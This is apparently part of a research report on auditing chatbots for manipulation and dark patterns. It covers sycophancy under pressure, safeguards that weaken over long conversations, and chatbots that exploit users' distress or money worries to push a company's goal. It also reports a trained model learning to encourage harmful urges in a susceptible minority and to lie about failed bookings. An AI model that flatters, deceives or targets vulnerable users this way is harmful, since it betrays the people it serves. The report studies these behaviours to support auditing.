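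When users asked for help, all three chatbots mostly gave practical support. They differed more when users expressed distress they were feeling. In those cases, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to offer practical support than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika, which mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its transcripts came from 112 characters.

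These differences may come from the datasets as much as from the products. People who chat weekly for a research project may behave differently from people who choose which of their private conversations to donate. A few very long transcripts also contained most of the Replika turns; the average length was 564 turns, but the median was 30.

The four-week comparison is more informative because it follows one chatbot and one group of people. GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask a follow-up question each week, by 6.5 percentage points after distress with an outside cause and by 8.3 points after distress from within, or about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Boundaries, pushback and referrals became more common after distress from within, by 3.7 points a week. Together they grew from 1.0% to 2.5% of all GPT-4.1's replies. Over half of that growth was boundary-setting, and only 8%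 was substantive pushback, where the chatbot challenges what the user has said.

Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement from users in distress, but the chatbot may have asked fewer questions because it remembered earlier conversations. By week four, it may already have known about a user's difficult boss, and a good friend would ask fewer questions by then too. The labels record only whether the chatbot asked a question, so they can't show whether it already had the information it needed.

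The statistical evidence is also uneven. In the raw frequencies, the decline was clear after distress with an external cause but not statistically significant after distress with an internal cause, even though the main method had found the larger effect there. Because GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, the method is of more lasting interest than the numbers.

Gemini's labels for pushback need particular caution. Judged against two human annotators, Gemini found only 29–34% of the replies that belonged under boundary, pushback or referral, although 85–92% of the replies it put in that category were correct. If the same error rates applied to the whole dataset, the true frequency would be nearly three times the reported one. An audit that relied on these labels could therefore badly underestimate how often a chatbot challenges its users. The upward trend is a safer conclusion, and labels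 from a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, also showed it.

### When a question is care and when it is a hook

Chu and colleagues treat follow-up questions as good for distressed users, because the questions may help them work through a problem instead of brooding on it, but research on prolonged engagement often treats such questions as a warning sign. To create training examples of turn amplification, Coalson and colleagues told a model to keep asking relevant questions and never finish the answer. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots' social behaviour, prohibits "engagement hooks", which include any tactic that extends a conversation beyond what the user asked for. A chatbot that asks fewer questions might therefore do worse on one audit and better on another, even if neither audit is wrong.

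The disagreement largely disappears once the label includes the state. Take the question "Do you want to tell me what happened?"

| State | What the question does | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| The user has just said that their cat died | Invites them to talk about something they raised | Care |
| The user has said goodnight for the third time | Gives them another reason to stay | Hook |
| The user has asked for the number of a crisis line | Delays an answer they need now | Obstruction |
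| The user told the whole story an hour ago | Makes them repeat it | Probably a memory failure |

An auditor studying farewells can't use the five states unchanged, because none of them means "trying to leave". The instructions to Gemini gave "I am going to sleep" as an example of small talk, and required the label "other" for replies in small talk, even if the chatbot asked a question. This is reasonable in a study of distress, but in an audit of farewells it would exclude most of the hooks from the count.

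Adding states has two drawbacks. The researchers found that annotators agreed less when they used finer categories, and each extra category leaves fewer examples in the others. A sensible compromise is to add only the states that would change a label, such as a goodbye, a request for a direct answer or an instruction to stop.

Conversation length can't show whether a message was caring or a ploy to keep the user talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. The romance may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to bring it up.

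### How an average can hide a change

Labels that depend on the state also need totals that depend on the state. A chatbot's overall rate of follow-up questions is

P(question) = Σ P(state) × π(question | state)

In an invented example, users are in distress in 10% of turns. The chatbot used to ask a follow-up question in 30% of those turns and now does so in 15%. In all other turns the rate stays at 20%.

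Before: 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 21%

After: 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 19.5%

The overall rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points, although distressed users now get half as many questions. If the rate in other turns rose from 20% to just under 22% at the same time, the overall rate wouldn't change.

The overall rate can also change without a change in policy. Under the original policy, if the share of turns showing distress rose from 10% to 30%, the overall rate would rise from 21% to 23%. A company might then appear to have made its chatbot ask more questions, when in fact its users had expressed distress more often.

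Chu and colleagues checked for this by recalculating GPT-4.1's weekly rates with the mix of user states fixed at its first-week values. The overall rate of follow-up questions fell by 6.3 points with the mix fixed and 6.2 points without the correction. An auditor would have noticed this decline from the total alone, so averages don't always hide a change as well as in the invented example. But the total wouldn't have shown where the decline was steepest. In turns without vulnerability, the estimated fall was only about one point a week and wasn't statistically significant.

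### Do chatbots give in more as conversations get longer?

Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, including those in their own earlier replies. If a chatbot accepts a false premise in its tenth reply, that reply becomes part of the input for its eleventh. This gives some reason to expect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, to grow over a long conversation.

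*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models could hold a correct position. A simulated user, played by another language model, insisted on a false claim and gave a new argument each time the target model disagreed. The conversation ended when the target asserted the false claim as its own view, or after 25 replies. The table gives the results for 100 questions with a false assumption.

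| Model | Gave in within 5 replies | Within 10 | Within 25 | Held for 20, then gave in by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 2 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 7 of 42 |

The totals are cumulative, so they can never fall. They would grow with the length of the conversation even if the model were equally likely to give in at every reply, so their rise does not by itself show that the model's resistance steadily erodes.

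The last column, calculated from the published totals, shows that Claude Sonnet 5 gave in on 42 of 100 questions in the first five replies, but on only 2 of the remaining 28 in the last five. The early figure includes three questions where its first answer was already wrong. The results provide no evidence that each further challenge was harder to resist than the last. They also don't show that the model's resistance grew, because the questions left at the end were presumably those it was least likely to give in on.

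They do show that short tests miss failures. In a second set of 100 questions, which assumed that a stereotype was true, GPT-5.6 Terra never gave in within five replies but gave in on 20 questions within 25 replies. The simulated user was instructed never to concede anything, so these percentages come from a stress test and don't estimate what happens in ordinary chats. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A human annotator agreed with its verdict on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

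A similar problem affects comparisons between opening replies and longer conversations. Huang and colleagues found that Grok 4.7 broke at least one of their rules in 32% of single replies and 39% of conversations with two to five user messages. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also did worse in the longer test. But longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, because a single reply that breaks a rule makes the whole conversation count as a failure. The researchers had also picked conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine and a later one wasn't.

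In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge reread 300 five-turn conversations one reply at a time to avoid cumulative totals. The model kept the same position throughout in only 31.5% of them, and in 26.6% it moved from neutrality or refusal to agreement with the claim under discussion. Models drifted less towards the user's side when users argued indirectly, because they tended to concede the users' arguments from the first reply. A lack of change can therefore mean that a model held its position or that it conceded at the start, so auditors need to report the starting level as well as the change.

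### Safeguards in long conversations

The clearest way to isolate the effect of history is to keep the test message the same and vary what comes before it. Nicholls and colleagues did this with Lee's conversation, sending the same 12 test messages after 0, 50 and 116 earlier messages. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as confirming the delusion or advising Lee to act on it. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast already averaged 1.65 with no history and didn't change significantly.

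By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored higher on safety behaviour, such as questioning the delusion and suggesting outside help, as the history grew. Their replies often acknowledged earlier mistakes in the conversation and used the established relationship to encourage Lee to get help. A test without history would have underestimated both the danger of some models and the safeguards of others. The study used only one delusional history and mostly one reply per test, but the contrast between models is large enough to reject any general rule that longer conversations make chatbots less safe.

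Differences between models can also appear only later in a conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who gradually became psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the messages as a mental health concern on day 3, perhaps too early. Claude Opus 4.1 did so only on day 21, and four models never did. The user's symptoms became more obvious over the month, so late recognition doesn't show that a longer history helped. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently recognised the problem from day 21 but never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot. In an audit of prolonged engagement, whether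 a model suggests a break matters as much as whether it recognises the problem.

Warning signs are harder to detect when spread over a conversation. Peart (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, compared concentrated and dispersed signs of distress in more than 7,400 conversations, judging the replies by support workers' standards. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standards in 26–59% of conversations with concentrated signs, but only 3–6% with dispersed ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met them in 68–97% and 59–87%. A benchmark that puts all the signs of distress in one message would overstate how well all six models respond to people who reveal their troubles gradually.

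Some evidence suggests that a purpose-built system can avoid this decline. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system that monitors whole conversations for signs of risk. It performed about as well in conversations of 11–18 turns as in those of up to 10. That range is short, and although the difference was not statistically significant, there could still be a small decline.

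*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of real conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and scored the replies of newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm, after the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages increased relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, by about 6 percentage points. The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero. Safeguards can therefore weaken without the chatbot becoming more sycophantic, so an auditor should measure the two separately.

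Replaying a history has an important limit. The new model's replies never become part of the conversation, because the next test goes back to the original transcript. For any particular state, the chance that a user both gets there and receives a harmful reply is

P(reaching the state) × P(harmful reply | state)

A replay estimates only the second factor. A model that would have challenged the delusion in its third reply might never reach the state in which it fails the test. Tests with simulated users let each model shape its own conversation, but the models then end up in different states, and the results depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

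Replays can also omit parts of the original chatbot's state. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in 50% of replayed replies, compared with 86% in the original transcripts, most of which came from the same model. Moore and colleagues expected some of this gap because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations, but the replay also lacked the original system prompts and any memory from other conversations. Memory can change a model's replies considerably. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users and found that agreement increased most when the context was a stored user profile.

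## Personalisation: when every user has a different journey

Gray and colleagues labelled the customer's own usage totals in the Iliad Flow "personalisation". But the totals always appeared in the same place, so one task flow covered every customer. Purohit and colleagues could likewise study the McDonald's kiosk by following one hurried customer, because anyone else who pressed the same buttons would presumably have seen the same screens.

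A chatbot can adapt both its tactics and their timing to each user. Suppose two people tell the same companion "I should go to sleep," and the companion has stored that one fears being abandoned and the other loves astronomy. It uses guilt on the first, replying "So you're leaving me too?", and curiosity on the second, replying "Before you go, did you hear what the telescope found?" If the app also messages each of them at the hour when they usually feel low, the timing differs too. After a month their journeys may have little in common, although the same response policy produced both.

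### How a chatbot comes to treat users differently

Personalisation can enter a conversation by at least four routes, and an auditor needs something different to reproduce each one.

| Route | Where the information comes from | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Notes and extracts from the user's earlier sessions | An account with a similar history |
| Inferred traits | Clues in the current messages, such as a low mood or a mention of debt | Pairs of messages that differ in one clue |
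| Chosen persona | The user's own settings, such as a jealous boyfriend | The same settings |
| Training on user approval | Ratings that many people gave to earlier replies | Access to the training process, or tests with many kinds of user |

Users know which persona they chose, and some services let them read and delete stored memories. Inferred traits are harder to inspect because the software doesn't have to record that a user is lonely. A message that sounds lonely changes the probabilities of the words in the chatbot's reply. Switching off memory therefore removes only one of the four routes to personalisation.

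What people tell a chatbot can also affect what they see elsewhere. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 15 chatbots shared chat identifiers or the web addresses of conversations with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. Three of them also shared text from the conversations. Meta has announced that it will use people's conversations with its AI to target advertising on its social media platforms, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). Meta said it would exclude sensitive topics such as health and political views. The blueprint for a service like this has to extend beyond the chat window, because someone may mention a problem to the chatbot and see a related offer on Instagram.

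### Learning which users to manipulate

Developers usually pay people to rate a model's replies. Ratings from ordinary users cost nothing and reflect what satisfies customers, so companies have good reason to train on those too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users and studied what could go wrong. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then adjusted the chatbot to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the process with the new version.

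In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most disapproved if the chatbot encouraged the urge, but a minority approved. A short background description of each user portrayed those in the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and everyone else as independent. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

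Nobody had told the model to treat the groups differently. It could get the most approval only by giving each group what that group liked, and the descriptions contained enough information to tell the groups apart. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. This makes auditing harder, because auditors may not think to test the clue that triggers the harmful behaviour.

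Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than before training. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but backfired in another, where a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying but began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

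The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The models were small, and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The researchers chose the 2% figure, so it doesn't estimate how many real users are susceptible. The experiment still shows that targeted manipulation can arise without anyone intending it, which matters for definitions of dark patterns that require intent.

Problems with user feedback have since appeared outside such simulations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew after it excessively validated users' harmful or delusional statements. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites OpenAI's disclosures about sycophancy as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback, and also shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could insert false information into a model's answers for everyone. Neither case is evidence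 of selective targeting. A change that affects everyone is much easier to catch, because an auditor can find it from any account.

### When the company supplies the goal

More recent models can exploit a vulnerable user without special training if the business that deploys them gives them a sales goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 540 everyday choices between two options. They first recorded which option a model recommended on its own, then used the system prompt to tell it to promote the other one. In one example, an airline's assistant without a sales goal recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher in all 20 trials. After the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take it.

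Each simulated customer either disclosed a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or stated the opposite. The second version is necessary because a salesperson can exploit that too ("since money isn't an issue, why not treat yourself?"). The researchers counted how often a reply used the customer's situation as leverage and calculated

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, vulnerable customers) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, other customers)

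For instance, if the goal raised the rate from 2% to 20% for anxious customers and from 1% to 9% for calm ones, the targeting effect would be 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes any pushiness that affects both groups equally.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used distress or money worries to do it. Averaged over the nine openly available models, the targeting effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. The effect was absent for customers with nobody to talk to and slightly negative for those who knew little about the subject, so an auditor who tested only those two traits would have missed the problem.

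Two of the OpenAI models behaved much better. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini often promoted it, but was less likely to use money as leverage when the customer was short of money. In one case, it advised such a customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

The study examined only the assistants' single replies to invented customers, so it did not measure whether anyone would have followed the advice. Still, the matched pairs are a good model for an audit because they isolate the effect of one disclosure. Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to distinguish exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones. These were 79% accurate when given only the reply and 83% accurate when also given the customer's message. However, when the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained only on openly stated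 goals were little better than chance at identifying whether a company's instruction had prompted the pitch.

### Does knowing the user make a chatbot more persuasive?

The evidence is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as their age or politics. People who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If half of the people debating a human had moved, for example, 64.5% of those debating GPT-4 with this information would have.

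Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that the information helped, but the comparison was with human opponents, so it doesn't directly measure how much GPT-4 gained from the information. GPT-4's advantages with and without it could be close in size even though only one was statistically significant.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a far larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. The researchers personalised the conversations by giving models the person's initial opinion and reasons, by training them on such information along with demographic details, or by using that information to select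 the most promising reply. The table compares the average effect of personalisation with that of other changes.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply, for openly available models | 2.32 |
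| The same method, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o with different training | 3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |

No method of personalisation added more than one point. Instructing models to use facts improved persuasion by 27% in relative terms, and training improved it by as much as 51%. But the training method that worked so well on openly available models added only 0.63 points to commercial ones, close to the gain from personalisation. Still, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points, so a developer's ordinary training can matter a great deal. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

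Earlier studies of written messages disagree in the same way. According to Jiang and colleagues, Matz and co-authors found in 2024 that personalised messages from language models worked better than generic ones, while Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages added little.

The large trial is by far the stronger evidence on the average effect of a user profile in a short political conversation. It is weaker evidence about companions. The "unpersonalised" chatbots could still respond to whatever the person had just written, so the trial measured what a profile adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal. The conversations also lasted only about nine minutes on average, so the trial can't show what a companion could do with the things a user had confided over a year.

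An average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. If personalisation moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would be

0.02 × 21.5 = 0.43

Nothing in the trial suggests that this happened, but an average can't rule it out, and Williams and colleagues warned about this pattern.

### Steering people towards sponsored books

Shopping experiments have found much larger effects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the displayed books "sponsored". Afterwards, participants who had noticed any bias tried to name the books the system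 had favoured. The last column gives the average share of their guesses that were correct, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
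| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to chat made little difference on its own, but instructing the chatbot to persuade users made a very large one. Only 22.3% of people who used the persuading chatbot without labels noticed any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent.

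The researchers correctly concluded that labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but this does not prove that labels are useless. The published margins of error are consistent with anything from a one-point increase in persuasion to a fall of about 12 points. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. It is safer to conclude that most of the steering remained when labels were added.

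One of the chatbot's sales tactics was personalisation, which appeared 65 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books can't have suited participants better on average. The chatbot was using information about participants to justify recommendations it made for another reason. But downplaying the alternatives seems to have influenced choices more. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added more caveats to unsponsored books or described them less enthusiastically. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign the chatbot's tactics.

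People who notice that a chatbot is steering them may still be swayed. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), steering changed which of two books 36% of participants chose, and it still worked on people who correctly guessed which book the chatbot favoured.

How a user asks can matter more than who they are. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) followed up an earlier finding that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. The most effective short request a user could add cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten openly available models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. A simulated shopper who always asks for a comparison table could therefore miss sponsored recommendations that less methodical customers would get. Auditors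 should vary how their simulated users ask as well as who they are.

### Which assistants carry advertising

ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot carry ads. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By the end of August, ads were available in over 40 countries and earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Google shows ads in its AI search features but not yet in the Gemini app. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that Google DeepMind is hiring an engineering director to develop Gemini ads that would use clues from several messages to match people with products.

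Ads in ChatGPT are personalised too. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads among the factors that determine which ad appears. Users can turn this personalisation off. The company labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers, excludes them from conversations about health or politics, and says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes.

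If that is true, ChatGPT's ads most resemble the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first, which had no clear advantage over the search page. The 61.2% result came from a model instructed to sell. An auditor should therefore record the ads but examine the answers beside them more closely. People on ChatGPT's free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages, which makes a comparison convenient. The auditor could give matched accounts the same history, turn ads off in half of them, and check whether the answers recommend advertisers' products equally often. Comparing free accounts with expensive ones would be less informative, since those plans may differ in other ways.

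Participants in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) called ads inside the chatbot's answers manipulative and intrusive after the researchers disclosed them. They also tried to change their privacy settings by asking the chatbot instead of using the disclosure, so an audit should check whether such a request has any effect.

### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose 2% of users receive a harmful version of a chatbot, and the auditor examines n accounts drawn at random from all users. By the formula used for test goodbyes, the chance of missing every affected account is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor needs

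0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

or 149 accounts. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the share affected, which gives 150 here and 3,000 for a share of one in a thousand.

The auditor needs more accounts if the behaviour is intermittent. If, for example, each conversation an affected user has carries an independent one-in-four chance of showing it, reading several conversations from each account reduces the number of accounts required but increases the total number of conversations to read.

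| Conversations read per account | Accounts needed | Conversations read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 598 | 598 |
| 5 | 195 | 975 |
| 10 | 158 | 1,580 |

These figures give only the chance that the sample contains at least one example. The auditor still has to recognise it, and a single odd conversation among 598 is easy to dismiss as a glitch. Measuring how common the problem is would take a much larger sample.

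The calculation also assumes that the auditor can draw real users at random, which usually requires the company's cooperation or a large group of volunteers. Most outside audits create accounts instead. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit with 91 simulated accounts, which found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. A random sample of 91 users would have an 84% chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up 2% of users. That sample size was probably adequate for a study of ads, which the company shows openly to many people, but it would be small for a search for rare manipulation.

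New accounts also lack a chat history, which matters even more here than it did for notifications. If a chatbot manipulates people only after storing months of what they have confided, an audit using new accounts won't detect it, even with ten thousand of them.

Matched pairs need fewer conversations than a random sample because the auditor doesn't have to wait for a susceptible user to turn up. The auditor writes two user histories that differ in one trait, then sends the chatbot the same messages with each history. A few dozen repetitions can reveal a large difference in its responses. But the auditor may pick the wrong trait, so it makes sense to use matched pairs for known vulnerabilities and a random sample of real conversations to look for unknown ones.

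### Different treatment can be better treatment

Many of the differences an audit finds will be good for users. A chatbot that remembers a nut allergy gives better recipes, and it can explain things more simply to a beginner. GPT-5.4-mini treated customers who were short of money differently by protecting them from a sales pitch. An audit that only checked whether matched customers got different replies would have grouped it with the models that exploited customers who were short of money.

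The auditor therefore has to compare outcomes separately for each kind of user. The most useful comparison is between the same user with and without personalisation, for example by switching memory off. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which personas based on survey data browse a service under different conditions and the auditor compares each persona only with itself. This is meant to cancel out any oddities in how the language model plays a persona. It works if the oddities have the same effect in both conditions, but a simulated user that is unrealistically easy to flatter would distort only the results with personalisation.

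Satisfaction is a poor measure of how people fare. The book buyers who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, but no more confident that their book suited them. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and co-authors in which advisers with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, and people still rated them helpful. Counting manipulative messages isn't enough either, because *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of 10,101 people, found that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it succeeds.

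Better measures include the price paid, how well the choice meets the needs the user stated at the start, and whether users who wanted to leave managed to. Another is whether people stand by their choice once they know about the steering. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, then repeated the offer after revealing which books were sponsored. At first, people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. After the disclosure, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with a negligible 1.2 points in the search group. By this measure, most people were as willing to keep their book as before, but a minority no longer wanted it.

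## Whether the steps add up to harm

A companion that answers every goodnight with a hint of something interesting may do little harm. The most effective hint in the farewell experiments delayed people by about 82 seconds, which would add up to 41 minutes over a month of nightly goodbyes. The same hints would matter much more if each one made the next harder to resist, or if they kept someone awake who was already short of sleep. A timeline of dark patterns looks the same in all these cases. An auditor needs evidence of how the patterns affect each other and how months of use affect people to tell the cases apart.

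### Measuring amplification

To test whether two tactics amplify each other, researchers need to assign users at random to four groups. In a hypothetical test of guilt and curiosity, they would count how many people are still talking five minutes after saying goodbye.

| Reply to the goodbye | Still talking, per 100 users | Difference from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | – |
| Guilt only | 15 | +5 |
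| Curiosity only | 15 | +5 |
| Guilt, then curiosity | 28 | +18 |

amplification = joint effect − (effect of guilt + effect of curiosity) = 18 − (5 + 5) = 8

Of the 18 extra people who stayed, 8 stayed because of the combination. If that number were zero, the effects would simply add up. If it were negative, the tactics would weaken each other, for instance because the guilt makes people suspicious of the hint that follows.

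Amplification is much harder to detect than an ordinary effect. With these numbers, researchers would need about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the two tactics together keep people talking. To have the same chance of detecting the 8-point surplus, they would need about 670 per group, or nearly 2,700 in total, because the surplus is smaller than the joint effect and its estimate contains the random error of four groups instead of two.

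Researchers should also choose the scale, additive or multiplicative, in advance. If each tactic multiplied the number of people who stayed by 1.5, the pair would keep 22.5 in 100 without any interaction, and the surplus would shrink from 8 to 5.5. To claim that order matters, researchers need a fifth group that gets curiosity first and guilt second, because the other four can show only that the combination matters.

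### The closest tests so far

No published study appears to have run this test on two dark patterns in a chatbot. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the manipulative chatbots could choose from three randomly drawn tactics at each turn and had instructions to vary them, so no group met one tactic alone. The farewell researchers tested whether a hint works better after a longer chat, but that combines a tactic with time, not with a second tactic.

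*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) has the closest design. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour by a chosen amount. Here, the vector made Llama 3.1 70B either more or less "relationship-seeking", which covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. In the larger of two trials, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session.

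Kirk and colleagues looked for people who liked the chatbot less as the month went on but felt sadder when each week's conversations ended, a pattern they called a sign of dependency. One more person fitted this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The figure was also 23 for discussing personal topics instead of policy, and 11 for the two combined.

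The numbers fit plain addition, even though they look like amplification. One in 23 is about 4.3 percentage points, so two such effects make 8.7, and one in 11 is 9.1. But the sum would have been close to the joint effect even with strong amplification, because each separate figure is an average over people with and without the other factor. In the invented example, guilt adds 5 people without curiosity and 13 with it, an average of 9. Curiosity also averages 9, and the two averages add up to 18, the same as the joint effect. The sum always equals the joint effect when the groups are the same size, so researchers have to report all four groups separately to reveal amplification.

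Even then, the trial would be an imperfect test of whether dark patterns amplify each other, because talking about personal matters isn't a dark pattern and the relationship-seeking versions combined several behaviours.

In the trial, people became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking version and less attached to the most intense one. An auditor who only added up expressions of affection would probably still rate the most intense version as the greatest risk.

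### People who chose a companion

People who use companion apps differ from non-users before they start. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed participants before their larger trial, younger people and heavy AI users were more likely to have turned to AI for companionship or support. If lonely people also seek out companion apps, users will be lonelier than non-users even if the app helps them.

Researchers can partly overcome this by following the same users over time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how much chatting was part of users' daily lives, how much users relied on the chatbot for companionship, and how much users told it about themselves.

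People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and to use it more for companionship and disclose more to it. Those who were more engaged at follow-up reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. But engagement at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and engagement at follow-up. There was a tiny indirect link through continued use, with each standard deviation of initial intensity associated with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

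The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured current use, time with other people and current well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone might lose their job, become depressed, stop seeing friends and then turn to a chatbot for company. Their answers would fit the theory that chatbots displace friends, even though the chatbot caused none of it. The first survey didn't ask about time with other people, so the study can't show whether that time fell. This design can't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being through lower human interaction.

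The study also lost 63% of its participants. Most of them had stopped using the survey platform, which is less worrying than if they had left for reasons related to the chatbot. But heavy users and people with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. The researchers could correct only for the differences they had measured.

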